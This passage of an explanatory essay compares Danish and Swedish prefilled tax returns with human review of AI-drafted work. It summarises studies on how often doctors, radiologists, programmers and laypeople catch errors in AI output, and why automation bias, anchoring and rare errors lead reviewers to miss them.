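Most of the remaining safeguards check what the citizen types. The simplest hides fields that a person is unlikely to need. After Denmark introduced the tailored notice, seven selected checks rejected about a third fewer entries, presumably because people could no longer put a figure in the wrong box.

Since 2006, automatic checks have also refused entries that contradict other information or are very unlikely. If an unemployed person claims a commuting deduction, or someone claims far more than her wages make plausible, the system rejects the figure and shows her how to contact the agency. Other checks accept the entry but hold back the new notice until an official has looked at it. Taxpayers triggered the checks about 2 million times in 2023, according to Skattestyrelsen's *Digitale kontroller forhindrer fejl og snyd på årsopgørelsen* (2024). The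 checks stopped around 1.3 million people, counting a person once for each different check she triggered.

For 24 of the checks that refuse entries, officials compared people's first rejected entries for 2021 with their latest notices and found a difference of about 435 million kroner in tax. This estimate of the tax that would have been lost without the checks may be too high. Some people would have noticed a typing error without help, and others may have given up a deduction they were entitled to rather than argue with the agency. The checks led to about 6,100 written enquiries that year, which took 34 full-time staff to handle.

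Another tool scores each entry by how unusual it looks, partly by comparing it with the person's earlier years. From 2020 to 2023 it sent more than 5,600 returns to officials, who found errors or cheating in nearly 90% of them. The tool therefore rarely wastes officials' time, but it may still miss most errors. Officials closed 1,255 of its cases in 2022, while the random audit for that income year estimated 330,000 errors in commuting deductions alone.

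Australia uses a version that warns people without stopping them. In 2020 the tax office asked about 340,000 users of the online return to check specific entries that looked odd beside those of similar taxpayers. Only 45% checked, which is fewer than one might expect from people who were already filing. About two thirds of those who checked made a change.

Under real-time verification, taxpayers must supply more evidence before the system accepts a claim. *Using real-time verification of self-reported information to reduce tax evasion* (Hedeager and Skov, 2021) discusses this approach. Denmark's leading example is a 2013 module for people who deduct child support or alimony. They used to enter only an amount, but now they must also supply details that the system cross-checks before it allows the deduction. Kreiner classes this as "semi third-party reporting", because the claim still comes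 from the taxpayer but no longer rests on their word alone. Officials estimate that the module brings in about 150 million kroner a year, which is over 900 kroner for each of the roughly 160,000 people who had the deduction in 2013.

An audit may still find errors that get past all of this, and it also changes what people report afterwards. In the Danish experiment, people the authority had audited declared on average 2,557 kroner more income the next year than people it had not audited, or about 30 øre for every krone of correction. More than 90% of the increase was in income they reported themselves, since there was little room for improvement in their other income.

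Most people will never be audited, because auditing them would cost more than it would bring in. At 2009 prices, auditing a wage earner with a risk flag cost 700 kroner and yielded about 4,600, counting both the corrected tax and better reporting later. Auditing a wage earner without a flag cost the same and yielded 150. These unflagged wage earners made up 80% of the population. The accuracy of their returns depends almost entirely on what happens before and during filing.

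### How much depends on the reader?

The Danish system relies very little on taxpayers to check their wages, pensions and bank interest. If more than 99% of wage income by value is already right when the return arrives, even a perfect review by every employee could correct less than 1% of it. An inattentive review would make little difference to the total, although it could matter a great deal to the few people with a large error. The fields are also locked, so inattentive or dishonest people can't easily introduce errors.

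Deductions differ because taxpayers supply about a quarter of them by value. If nobody opened the notice, a million commuters would pay too much tax. But here taxpayers are providing information the authority lacks, not finding mistakes in information it has. Judging by the error rates, they do this rather badly, and the blocks exist mainly to limit the consequences.

In the official figures, someone who would have claimed too much for commuting but never logs in counts as having reported correctly. A forgotten deduction counts as an error only if the auditor notices it, so a country could report high compliance while many of its citizens paid too much.

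The citizen's check may still help keep returns accurate. If a person spots a doubled salary and phones her employer, the employer corrects the report, and her return then shows no sign of the error. Neither country publishes how often this happens. Some employers may also take more care because they know that employees can see what they report. The tax agency could roughly estimate how much citizens' checks contribute by counting the corrections that reporting bodies make in the weeks after the notices open, provided that it recorded who found each error.

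Present evidence suggests that prefilled returns are accurate mostly because of independent reporters, locked fields and automatic checks, and that taxpayers' review adds a small, unmeasured amount. People who approve AI drafts as quickly as Danes approve their tax notices could expect similar accuracy only if comparable safeguards had already made the drafts nearly as reliable.

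## How often do people catch errors in AI-drafted work?

Danish wage reports are more than 99% accurate, measured by the tax they account for, before anyone opens a tax notice. AI drafts often contain many more errors, though the number depends on who counts them. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 medical notes from three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a consultation. It found 13,678 possible errors. The researchers dropped the unimportant ones and had two AI models try to refute the rest, which left 618.

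Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a confirmed error, depending on the standard applied. With the same model and the same evidence, changing the wording of the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

The usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. How much this helps depends on what share of the errors the clinician catches. Many researchers measure that share by planting errors, as the British and Cologne researchers did in their tax returns, while others use mistakes the AI made on its own.

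### Replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help staff with the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to such messages. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which had planted errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

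Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one doctor fixed all four errors. Afterwards, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

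Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 65% missed the error. At least a fifth must therefore have edited the draft and left the error in, perhaps because they were focused on the wording. This makes an edit weak evidence that the reviewer has checked the facts.

This was a small simulation with invented patients, so the doctors couldn't harm anyone by being careless and had no memories of the patient to compare with the draft. It tested only four errors, but the doctors missed each at a similar rate, so one unusually obscure error can't explain why they caught so few on average.

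In everyday use, doctors seem to ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

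A doctor can ignore a draft without having found anything wrong with it, so the usage figures don't necessarily show that doctors were more careful than participants in the simulation. The drafts tended to be longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, and someone who only wants to write "yes, that's fine" may find it quicker to start afresh. The figures also don't show how many wrong replies reached patients.

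### Notes and hospital summaries

A study led by NYU Langone Health compared AI-drafted and physician-written summaries of patients' hospital stays, using 100 admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones. The residents' lighter editing therefore did not mean that the AI drafts were more accurate.

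In a more recent study of 384 hospital discharges, doctors used AI-generated text in their final note 57% of the time, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). A doctor who kept some of the text may have changed the rest, so this isn't strictly an acceptance rate.

In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists who oversee the model usually identify its hallucinations, and that cardiologists and the model together make fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they didn't notice.

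The same problem affects many studies that rely on real errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with the help of an AI scribe and rated the errors in 356 of them. Surveys of this kind can show what kinds of error physicians find but not what share they find, because nobody else has checked the notes for errors they missed.

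The best result comes from speech recognition, an older technology that is meant to transcribe a doctor's dictation word for word. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that 63.6% of notes had a clinically significant error before human checking and 7.8% did afterwards. If the checkers introduced no new errors, they removed all the clinically significant errors from about 88% of the faulty notes.

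An AI scribe's task is harder than speech recognition because it also involves selecting what to include. Someone checking a dictated note can look for words that make no sense, but a scribe's note may be fluent and still omit the patient's new blood-pressure tablet.

### X-rays and mammograms

Radiologists can find most planted errors in a report when they only have to proofread it. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test of 200 reports in which researchers planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. The fastest human reader took about 25 seconds per report. A radiologist who has to interpret a scan and approve a draft at the same time would probably catch fewer errors.

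A mammography experiment published in 2026 came closer to normal work. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that the radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. The median reader found 71% of the cancers without AI, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

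The comparison with unaided readers separates the effect of the AI from the difficulty of the scans. Out of 100 such cancers, radiologists would miss about 29 on their own and about 61 after a wrong suggestion, so roughly half of those 61 would have been missed anyway. The 33% detection rate reported by Biro and colleagues can't be split up this way, because it doesn't show how many of the four problems the doctors would have missed if they had written the replies themselves.

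An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Augmentation or erosion*, found an even larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on the radiologists' experience.

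But people don't always defer to AI more than to colleagues. In many breast screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who came after an AI with those who came after a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the final decision would be correct were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because, at the chosen setting, the AI raised more false alarms.

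As with the British tax returns, AI drafts that are right often enough can make the finished work more accurate, even when reviewers miss some of the errors. In one experiment, eight readers examined bedside chest X-rays and reported their findings in free text, in a structured form, or in a structured form prefilled by AI. The prefilled form improved diagnostic accuracy for every reader, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*.

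Acceptance rates in radiology are moderate and similar for reports by AI and by radiologists. In a large study of chest X-ray reports, doctors judged 70.5% of the AI's reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. These figures appear in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review. The doctors were rating the reports and didn't have to sign them.

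Three radiologists who wrote reports with a tool that suggested text accepted 59% of its suggestions overall, but their individual rates were 41%, 66% and 68%, according to *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*. An acceptance rate partly reflects the reviewer's habits, and with only three reviewers, one unusual reviewer can shift the overall rate a lot.

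### Labels and hard questions

Annotators label data, for instance so that developers can train or test an AI system. An AI often suggests the labels, and the annotator corrects the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment on this kind of work with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took effort.

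The British tax experiment had a similar result with its locked field, but in much smaller groups. The annotation experiment makes that result much harder to dismiss as chance. It also makes detection rates harder to interpret, because most studies will count an error as missed if a reviewer notices it but doesn't bother to fix it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 online participants judge an AI's answers to questions they mostly couldn't answer themselves. Each participant got four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed an answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model), and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers.

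The researchers tested the model on every question beforehand, then gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. The wrong answers were the model's own, so the researchers didn't have to invent plausible errors. They told participants that the model was usually right.

In the 192 cases where the model's earlier answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right answer 72 times, or 37.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. This figure overstates how often they caught the error themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. A few others had explanations such as the participant already knowing the answer. In 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from its responses.

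Participants also rejected some correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% for the model alone. With 768 answers in total, this means that they were right about 82% of the time when the model had been right. If the model is right on a share *p* of questions, and people keep reviewing in the same way, their accuracy will be

0.82*p* + 0.375(1 − *p*).

People would get more answers right than the model does only if the model is right less than about 68% of the time. Above that, they would do better by accepting everything it says. The calculation is only a rough guide, since people might defer more to a better model.

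More time to check didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 British freelancers saw answers from a stronger model, GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. The model was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if the model had also suggested what to research. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

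These people lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, so they were more like a taxpayer who doesn't know that a deduction exists, or a manager who approves a technical document from outside her field, than a doctor who reads a note on her own patient.

### Scientific abstracts

Studies of writing usually measure how much people change, which is easier to count than the errors they catch. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each from published papers, and analysed the work of 297. Some participants edited the original abstracts and others edited versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the original, and the participant could earn a $15 bonus if at least two accepted it.

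When the researchers didn't reveal who had written the abstract, people changed an average of 245 characters in the AI versions and 310 in the human ones. When they did reveal it, the averages were 210 and 248, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Telling people that a text came from AI therefore didn't make them edit it more, and may have made them edit it slightly less.

People rated the AI abstracts as more readable, which would be a good reason to change them less, so the lighter editing doesn't show that they overlooked more errors. The reviewers also accepted a similar share of abstracts in all four groups, between 71% and 77%.

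Hazra and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiment can't provide a detection rate. Someone could change 300 characters to improve the style and still leave a false result in place, as the doctors did when they edited a reply without correcting the advice. Changing one character could also be enough to correct the most important number in the abstract.

### Code

Programmers increasingly use coding agents, AI systems that write and change code on their own while a person oversees the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent defect" that passed the checks.

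One task was to add up a customer's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find the error by reading the code or by testing it with a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Rerunning the example from the instructions might not reveal it. The researchers had told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right.

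Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. It rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Practice may account for some of that increase.

The researchers also traced where each review went wrong, using the participants' messages, tests and edits:

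- In 6 of the 71 cases, people relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, they did some further checking, but only of a general kind, such as asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 5, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.
- In the remaining 28, they fixed it.

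By this count, people noticed 32 of the defects, or 45%, and fixed 39%. Most tax experiments record only whether the final figure is right, so they can't measure the two rates separately. The list also shows that outright rubber-stamping was rare. In more than nine cases out of ten, people did more than they had to, but their extra checks often couldn't have exposed the error.

They also seldom realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the code properly.

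The participants were mostly intermediate programmers working on small, unfamiliar tasks, and a third of the agent's solutions had a silent defect. Professionals reviewing changes to their own software know the code better, but they may have far more of it to read and less reason to expect an error. The study can't show which of these differences matters more.

### Court filings and tax returns

Some lawyers have signed court filings that cite cases an AI invented. These are clear failures of sign-off, because the lawyers could have looked up the cases before filing. But a count of these filings isn't enough to work out how often lawyers catch such errors.

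The number of filings that courts discover with invented citations doesn't show how often lawyers catch them, because corrected drafts never reach a court. Suppose 1,000 filings contain invented citations and courts discover them all. Lawyers would have caught the problem in half of the faulty drafts if they had corrected another 1,000 before filing, and in 99% if they had corrected 99,000. In practice, the number also leaves out filings whose invented citations neither the judge nor the other side noticed. It could grow because lawyers have become more careless or because more of them use AI.

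The most direct comparison with Denmark and Sweden would be people who have a chatbot draft their tax return, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors they catch. Researchers could adapt the British experiment by giving participants an invented taxpayer's documents and a chatbot's draft with a known error, which would be in the taxpayer's favour in some drafts and against the taxpayer in others. They would also need to give another group an identical draft from the tax authority, to see whether people check a chatbot's figures more carefully.

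The Danish authority's draft can remind a taxpayer of income she has forgotten, but even outside the laboratory, a chatbot that relies on what she tells it can't. If she forgets to mention a second job, the chatbot's draft will leave it out, and she may well overlook the job again when she reads the draft.

### The rates side by side

The table gives the share of errors or faulty cases that people caught in each study.

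| Work | Reviewers | What was wrong | Planted? | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | 20 doctors | Errors in 4 of 18 drafts | Yes | 33% |
| Mammograms, 2026 experiment | Radiologists | Cancers the AI missed | Researchers chose the cases | 39% |
| Mammograms, earlier experiment | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggested ratings | Yes | 20–46% |
| Answers to hard questions | 192 online participants | 1 of 4 answers | No | 37.5% |
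| Code from an agent | 36 programmers | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | Yes | 45% noticed, 39% fixed |
| Speech-recognition notes | Human checkers | Clinically significant errors | No | About 88% of faulty notes |
| Radiology reports, proofreading only | Radiologists | Errors in the text | Yes | 80–89% |

In the first five rows, people caught fewer than half of the errors. The average of these rows, about 40%, means very little as an estimate of how many errors reviewers catch in AI-drafted work.

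The studies measure different things. The mammogram rate is the share of cancers found or of scans rated correctly, whether or not the radiologist noticed that the AI was wrong. Participants could get the hard questions right half the time by guessing, but a programmer is very unlikely to repair a billing program by luck.

The average would also depend on which errors the researchers chose. In the coding study, the same group of people fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Depending on which kind of task the researchers had used throughout, human oversight of coding agents could have looked nearly useless or fairly good. Researchers plant the errors they think are worth testing, and nobody has shown that these match the errors AI makes in ordinary use.

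Even if studies used only real errors, the share caught would depend on what researchers counted as an error. Suppose a doctor reads 100 notes from an AI scribe and corrects 20 that are wrong by any standard. She has caught 71% of the faulty notes if 28 were wrong, as under the strictest standard in *One note in three*, but 21% if 97 were wrong, as under the loosest.

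## Why do reviewers miss errors, and does expertise help?

Most of the people who missed errors in these experiments made an effort, so laziness can't be the whole explanation. Nearly all the programmers did extra checks on the agent's code, and some doctors edited a faulty reply but left the error in. Psychologists have found several other reasons why people overlook errors, and in some cases a careful check may not be worth the time.

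### Attention drifts from a reliable machine

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems or take advice from them. They concluded that people overlook a machine's failures mainly because other work draws their attention away from the task it is handling. They found this complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

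A reliable machine probably makes the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes an earlier review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits the tax experiment in Cologne, where half of the prefilled amounts were wrong and participants changed 93% of them. A Dane whose wages have been right on every notice for twenty years, or a doctor who has just read 200 good notes in a row, has had no such warning.

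### The draft becomes an anchor

An anchor is a figure or statement that people see early and then stay too close to when making their own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half of the images and far off on the rest.

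Leaving aside a constant, the second estimate was on average

0.55 × the expert's first estimate + 0.44 × the AI's estimate.

If an expert first estimated that 20% of the cells were tumour cells and the AI's estimate was 40%, her new estimate would be about 29%. That is a large change for a specialist who had already examined the same image.

If an expert's estimate and the AI's are independent and about equally good, their average is usually better than either, so it can be sensible for the expert to move about halfway towards the AI. The experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time. But they also moved towards the AI when this made their estimate worse. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of a medically important threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI's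 advice led to a correction. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes for the worse might have happened anyway.

Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. This time pressure raised the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts didn't cross to the wrong side of the threshold more often under time pressure, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the countdown.

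The pathologists at least had an estimate of their own. Many taxpayers open the draft without an expected refund in mind, and a manager who opens an AI-written report on a subject she hasn't thought about also has nothing of her own to compare it with.

### Fluent text passes for correct text

People often take text that is easy to read as more likely to be true. This used to be a reasonable shortcut for reviewers, because a writer who doesn't understand a subject tends to write about it badly. A senior doctor reviewing a junior doctor's note could look for errors where the writing was muddled. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the reviewer loses that clue. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible but false output rather than obvious failures.

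This mechanism has less direct evidence than the others. People edited the more readable AI abstracts less, but these had no planted errors, and the doctors who polished a faulty reply may not have known its advice was wrong. Researchers could test the mechanism by putting the same false statement into a fluent draft and a clumsy one, then comparing how many reviewers catch it.

Tax returns contain hardly any prose, so fluency can't explain much about why reviewers miss errors in them. But a wrong wage figure looks just like a right one, so, as with fluent text, the reader has no surface clue to the error.

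### People miss what they rarely see

If drafts are good, errors are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual searches, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes this result and lists many later experiments that found the same pattern.

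Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Some of the difference may have come from interruptions and fatigue during normal work, or from extra care in a session the radiologists knew was a study.

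A reviewer could miss rare errors because she has become worse at telling right from wrong, or because she now demands more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates the two. Let *s* be her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong drafts from right ones, and *k* her threshold for calling something wrong. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

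- the share of wrong drafts she flags is Φ(*s*/2 − *k*)
- the share of right drafts she flags by mistake is Φ(−*s*/2 − *k*)

With *s* = 2 and a neutral threshold of 0, she flags 84% of the wrong drafts and 16% of the right ones. If she raises the threshold to 0.7, these rates fall to 62% and about 4%. Her eyesight and knowledge haven't changed, but she more often sees something odd and decides it is probably fine.

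Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether people's thresholds or their sensitivity change when targets are rare. Thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The shift didn't differ significantly between novices and professionals. The true average is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign that researchers left weak results unpublished.

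The effect was also larger when the experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. This feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. A doctor who signs AI notes seldom learns whether she missed something, so her threshold may rise less than in many laboratory experiments. In some image-sorting tasks without feedback, people even become less strict as a category gets rarer, and start to include milder cases in it. A reviewer with excellent drafts might likewise begin to object to harmless wording. However, Caruso and colleagues note that withholding feedback in search tasks has mostly removed the shift without reversing it.

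A higher threshold may not be the only cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 screens for a T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and once Dewis and colleagues accounted for this, the target's rarity explained little more. The researchers doubt that mind wandering is the only cause, partly because the competing statistical models fitted almost equally well. Participants got no feedback, which may have kept their thresholds from rising much and made lapses of attention the main cause of missed targets.

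Finding a T among Ls is very different from noticing that a medical note lacks a drug. But if the effect carries over even partly, the detection rates in the AI experiments are too high for everyday work. About a fifth to a third of the drafts in those experiments were wrong. People who use a good AI tool every day would see errors less often and might miss a larger share of them.

### When a quick look is the sensible choice

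Everything so far treats a missed error as a failure, but checking takes time. A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the draft contains an error, *d* the chance that the check finds it, *L* the loss this would avoid and *c* the cost of checking.

Suppose a taxpayer thinks her return has a 5% chance of containing an error that would cost her 2,000 kroner, and that a careful check would find it 80% of the time. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 80 kroner. If she values her free time at 200 kroner an hour, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 24 minutes. The hour that the audit firm BDO recommends would cost her more than it saves.

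If drafts improve and *p* falls tenfold to 0.5%, the same check is worth 8 kroner, or less than two and a half minutes of time. The Danes who looked at their notices for 70 seconds may have been acting reasonably, since 70 seconds costs about 4 kroner at that rate. But they couldn't have done the careful check in that time, so their *d* would have been well below 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the taxpayer decides how long to keep checking. This version assumes that each ten minutes of checking halves the chance that an error remains. Ten minutes costs her 33 kroner, so she continues as long as the next ten minutes will save her more than that on average.

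| Drafts with an error | Time worth spending | Finished returns with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 minutes | 2.5% |
| 5% | 10 minutes | 2.5% |
| 3% | None | 3% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

When the share of wrong drafts falls from 10% to 5%, the finished returns don't improve, because people spend less time checking. At 3% the finished returns are slightly worse than at 5%, but only because the example counts time in ten-minute blocks. Once the drafts are good enough that nobody checks them, any further improvement in the drafts improves the finished returns by the same amount. So people can reasonably stop checking and still get better results than before, provided the drafts have become much better.

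This defence of light checking depends on the reviewer knowing *p*, which she estimates mainly from the errors she catches. If 5 drafts in 100 are wrong and she notices 40% of them, she sees only 2. She may then conclude that *p* is 2%, which makes a careful check look worth 32 kroner instead of 80. She checks less, catches fewer errors and becomes still more confident in the drafts.

*L* can also change as drafts improve. If an AI scribe stops making spelling mistakes but still occasionally invents an allergy, errors are rarer but more serious on average. With *p* at 0.5% and a loss equivalent to 200,000 kroner, the careful check is worth 800 kroner. People may not adjust to this as much as they should. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and frequency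 favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. That result depends on how large the rewards were, so it doesn't prove that people generally undervalue rare but serious errors.

The calculation changes again when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the reviewer cares about another person's loss only a tenth as much as her own. The 80-kroner check is then worth 8 kroner to her, so it is rational for her to stop after two and a half minutes, even though the two of them together would gain from 24 minutes of checking. Many reviewers of AI drafts have this problem, unlike taxpayers checking for errors that would cost them money.

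This model might explain why the British taxpayers missed errors in the experiments. The error cost them about £5, so if they thought that one draft in ten was wrong, even a perfect check was worth only 50p. At their average earnings, that was about 22 seconds of work, roughly the time it takes to add up two payments. The model works much less well for the Danish pension savers who kept their excess payments. The tax agency had told them about the problem, so *p* was close to 1, and the average excess was about 9,700 kroner. Saving time could explain their inaction only if they never read the message.

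### Pilots, radiologists and other experts

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where nearly all the users are experts. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a false report. Pilots missed unreported problems and acted on false reports, and some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from studies like this that automation bias affects experts and whole teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

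In a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience made little difference to how well radiologists normally rated mammograms, but experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists got 46% of cases right and the least experienced got 20%.

The more experienced pathologists in the 2026 experiment also relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), average reliance was about 0.5, and the estimated gap between those with under five years' experience and those with more than 15 was 0.18. Only two participants had under five years' experience, so the estimate for that group is shaky. The AI's advice improved the average estimate, so experts who ignored it may have been less accurate than they could have been.

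Experts can do serious harm by distrusting a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were about the same age and had also been to university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include rounds where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong,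 the estimated rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. If they are right, Parasuraman and Manzey were too pessimistic about training. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

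They also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of rounds. This result is hard to interpret. The analysis of the public covers 1,592 rounds, about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice, so it must include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was right and kept her answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

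### Selective deference

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two kinds of adviser. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets, which suggests that a colleague's draft could mislead them about as easily as a machine's.

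Public officials may also choose which advice to follow based on stereotypes. In 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on advice for public-sector decisions. In all three, people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whoever gave it. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't find this pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families receiving childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the civil servants' results may not apply to officials elsewhere, or to the same officials ten years later.

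Selective deference is sensible when reviewers rely more on a system because it has been well tested. But if they scrutinise a draft only when they dislike its conclusion, they leave in place errors that lead to conclusions they like, much as some taxpayers seem to leave errors in their own favour.

### Why the studies disagree

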